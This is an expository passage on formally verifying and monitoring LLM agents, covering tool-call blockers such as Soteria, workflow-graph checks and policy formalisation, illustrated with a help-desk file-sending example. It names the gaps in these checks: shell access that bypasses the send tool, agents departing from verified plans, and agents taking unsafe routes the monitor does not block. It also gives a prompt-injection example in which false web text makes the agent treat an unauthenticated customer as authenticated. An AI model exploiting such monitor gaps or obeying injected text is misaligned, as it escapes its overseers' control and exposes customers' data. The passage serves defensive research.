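The warnings clearly helped, but this is evidence about average behavior, not a proof. The learned chain contains only recorded steps and some guesses about the rest, whereas the predicate abstraction described earlier includes every step the policy can take.

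Suppose the help-desk agent's developer records 30 runs, and in all of them the owner authenticates before the agent sends the file. Counting gives a probability of 0 for sending the file without authentication. ProbGuard's default adds one imaginary observation for each step the domain allows. If an unauthenticated customer can authenticate, stay unauthenticated or receive the file, the estimate becomes 1/33, or about 3%. Neither estimate is based on an observed violation. By the earlier formula, 30 successful runs support only the claim that the failure rate is below 10%, with 95% confidence, and only for runs like those recorded.

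Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data. They used 30 runs for each household task, but by their formula, estimating the probability of safety to within 0.1 with 95% confidence requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs. A weaker guarantee that covers only the property being monitored requires 185 to 1,016.

The chain assumes that the chosen predicates capture everything that affects what happens next, and more recordings wouldn't fix a poor choice. A customer who forgot to authenticate and a fraudster with a convincing story are in the same abstract state, so the chain assigns both the same probability of receiving the file. The agent may also behave differently once it receives warnings, which weren't in the recorded runs.

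### Every path through a workflow

Many developers restrict the model's choice of tools by building a graph. Its nodes are steps, such as a call to the model, a tool or a human approval, and its edges show which step can follow. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs from the code of four popular agent frameworks and checks every path before the agent runs.

To check whether every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human approval step, the program deletes all approval steps and searches from the start. If it can still reach the tool, it has found a path that avoids approval. The same search works for authentication. Suppose a help-desk workflow normally goes from "read request" to "authenticate" to "send file", but a developer has added a shortcut for customers who want a second copy. After deleting "authenticate", the program still finds a path from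 "read request" through "second copy" to "send file", and reports it.

More complicated rules need memory, so the program adds a small automaton. If the rule is that review must follow every draft, the automaton records whether a draft is still waiting for review. The program then searches over pairs of a workflow step and an automaton state. Structural checks on a graph with 5,000 nodes took about a tenth of a second.

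Xavier and colleagues tested this on 18 small workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate mistakes. Five had structural defects such as dead ends, and ten had no human approval step, although some of those arguably didn't need one. These results illustrate what the tool can detect but don't measure how common the defects are. In one workflow, the tool found a missing review that ten random runs had not revealed.

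The guarantee covers every path in the graph, whatever text the model writes. But it holds only if the agent has no other way to act. If one step gives the model unrestricted access to a command line, the graph doesn't show what the model can do there. A framework that changes its workflow while running needs a new check after each change. The tool also has to recognise what each step does. In one framework, it identified human approval by looking for "human" in the step's name, so it could miss an approval step with a different name.

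The program also assumes that every branch is possible, so it may report a spurious violation on a branch whose conditions can't be met.

The graph also leaves out details that the rule may need. It can show that authentication comes before sending, but not whose file the agent sends, so the agent could authenticate one customer and then send another's file. And if the workflow continues to "send file" after authentication fails, passing through the authentication step doesn't show that the customer was authenticated.

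### Checking every action against a rule

A program placed between the agent and its tools can check these details, because it sees the customer, the file and the result of every call. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, use such a program with rules written as logical formulas. One rule for an airline agent says that before it cancels a reservation, it must have checked that same reservation and found that no flight has been flown. The help-desk rule has the same form:

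Every call that sends a file comes after a call that returned "true" when authenticating a customer who owns that file.

Before each tool call, the program adds the proposed call to the log of earlier ones and blocks the call if it would break any rule. Testing a rule takes little computation because every value in the log is known. If the log contains Ann's authentication but not Ben's, the program lets the agent send Ann's file but blocks it from sending Ben's.

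This amounts to an inductive invariant, like the one for the battery robot. The invariant is the set of all states in which every file sent so far was sent after its owner had authenticated. The run starts in this set because the agent hasn't sent anything yet. Only a call that sends a file could take the run out of the set, and the program blocks any such call that breaks the rule. The run therefore stays in the set, however long it lasts. The argument doesn't depend on the model's weights or the text it has read, so it holds for all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts and for any model the developer might switch to.

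It does rest on three assumptions:

- Every action goes through the check. An agent that can also run shell commands may be able to email the file without calling the send tool.
- The log is accurate. If the authentication tool accepts a stolen password, the program will treat the thief as the owner.
- The formula says what its authors meant.

An agent may face many such rules at once, and blocking its tool calls can leave it stuck. He and colleagues therefore have the agent first write a plan in a small programming language with branches and conditions. A solver-based verifier checks that the plan obeys the rules on every branch and can't get stuck. In one example, the verifier rejects a plan to cancel a reservation because it doesn't check for flown flights, before the agent calls any tool. When the program later blocks a call, the agent can look at the plan for another way to continue.

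The researchers tested this with four models on 207 tasks from an airline, a retailer and Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and documents. The table shows the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Tasks | Completed without Soteria | Completed without Soteria and without breaking a rule | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
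| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

No run with Soteria broke a rule, which was to be expected because the program that blocks actions uses the rules that define a violation. The completion rates are more informative. They rose a lot on the airline and retail tasks, so the rules and plans helped the agent do its job. On Toolathlon, the agent completed fewer tasks overall with Soteria, but it completed more tasks without a violation. Planning also made each airline task about 2.5 times as expensive for this model, while the Toolathlon tasks cost less than half as much as before.

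The guarantee comes from checking each call. When plans were verified but calls weren't checked, GPT-5.4-mini still broke a rule in 20% of airline tasks, because an agent doesn't always follow its plan.

### Rules about what must happen later

Blocking actions can enforce "authenticate before sending", because the agent can always comply by not sending, but it can't enforce a rule about what must happen after an action. For example, one Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Writing the file doesn't break the rule, and if the agent never reads it back, there may be no later action to block. For rules like this, He et al. check that every successful path through the plan includes the later step, and they check for unfinished steps when the agent says it is done. If the agent crashes between writing and reading, the required step is still left undone.

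Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause harm. If an agent cancels a customer's old flight and the program then blocks the new booking, the customer is left without a flight even though no rule was broken. The same problem arose with the battery robot, whose fallback was useless when it took over too late. The rule should therefore block the cancellation unless the new booking is possible, but somebody has to anticipate this case in advance.

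### Turning written policies into formal rules

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, so a guarantee depends on how accurately those policies are translated into formal rules. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and call this step the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated text into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a wrong formula can still look right, and a solver will enforce it anyway.

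People can check the formulas when there are few rules. In the Soteria study, a language model drafted the formulas and the researchers compared them with the policy clause by clause. Each of the three sets had 24 to 41 formulas and took a few hours. The researchers still found wrong and missing rules when they reviewed the results, and corrected them. A company deploying such a system would have to expect similar mistakes, which would affect customers before anyone noticed.

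Other tools automate parts of this work. *interwhen* (2026) has a language model write a formal specification, a program that checks it, and a Lean proof that the two agree. The proof rules out mistakes in the program, but the specification can still misstate the policy. *MANTRA* (2026) compares a formal model of the tools with a list of checks, using a solver to search for a short run on which they conflict. A conflict shows that at least one is wrong, but the solver cannot detect an error that both share.

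The written policy itself may also be wrong. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which generates workflows from written policies, warns that the workflows can repeat a policy's errors or add restrictions that the policy doesn't contain. It describes itself as a probabilistic aid and recommends that the policy's owners review the workflows.

Some rules also depend on facts that no tool reports directly. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract such facts from an agent's run and a solver to check them against the rules. In one example, a traveller has a budget of $800 and wants the hotel booking to start on the day the flight arrives. The trip costs $750, but the flight arrives on 16 March and the booking starts on the 15th, so the solver reports a violation. If the language model had misread the arrival date as the 15th, the solver would have proved that the trip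 followed the rules. The method judged runs more accurately than language models alone, but its proof is only as reliable as the extracted facts. The help-desk rule avoids this problem because it uses only the tool's own records. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) also uses solvers to check whether agents comply with policies.

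### Which steps are worth checking?

Checks take time and money, especially when a language model does the checking. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) studied where checks help an agent that repairs software. At each checked step, the model MiniMax-M2.7 proposed five actions and chose among them. The table shows results on 500 tasks, with costs relative to an agent without checks.

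| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks resolved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Closing steps | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| Steps that fix the code | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| All steps | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |

Checking a few steps near the end did slightly better than checking every fifth step and cost less. But the difference was only eight tasks out of 500, and each setting with checks was run only once. Three runs of the agent without checks varied by about 1.4 percentage points, so the order of the rows could be due to chance. The costs for closing and fixing steps also exclude the cost of running the model that decided which steps belonged to those groups.

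Zou and colleagues then trained a small model to decide when a check was needed. Checking the 3.4% of steps it selected raised the share of resolved tasks from 75.5% to 77.2% and increased the cost by 9%. The gain was about the same for an agent that used a different model. A few well-chosen checks can therefore probably improve an agent's work, but only slightly.

These experiments measured task success, and the result doesn't apply to safety. A mistake in an unchecked coding step may need one repair, which the agent can often make later. But if a safety check covers 4% of steps, the agent can send Ben's file during the other 96%.

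A developer can still save effort by choosing which steps to check based on what they do. The help-desk rule needs to be checked only when the agent tries to send a file, as long as the program also records every authentication. The check can be skipped at all other steps without weakening the guarantee. That isn't assured if the steps are chosen by the stage of the task or by a model's prediction of which steps matter.

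### Harms that no rule mentions

The main objection to this approach is that most harm comes from things nobody thought to forbid. Suppose Ann authenticates and the agent sends her file to Ben's address by mistake. The log contains Ann's authentication and she owns the file, so the program allows the call. The developer can add a rule that the address must come from the owner's account record, since Soteria's formulas can express where a value came from. Even with that rule, the agent might send the right file to the right address with another customer's details in the message.

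Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which this seems to have happened on a larger scale. A monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the survey gives most of the field's main findings its lowest rating for certainty. Still, it shows why an agent can be unsafe even when a monitor blocks most of its unsafe actions, since a model under pressure to finish a task tends to find routes that the rules don't block.

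A narrow guarantee can still be useful, even though no list of rules can make an agent safe in general. Agents usually have only a few tools whose effects are hard to undo, such as those that send files, pay money or delete databases. A guarantee that prioritizes tools by potential harm instead of by how often they are used should cover these first, since a person or a test has more time to catch mistakes elsewhere.

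A rule on such an action also holds where other evidence is weakest. Suppose false text on a web page leads the agent to treat Ben as authenticated. The recorded runs may contain nothing similar, and nobody will have checked that exact text token by token. The program still blocks the file because its own log contains no authentication for Ben.
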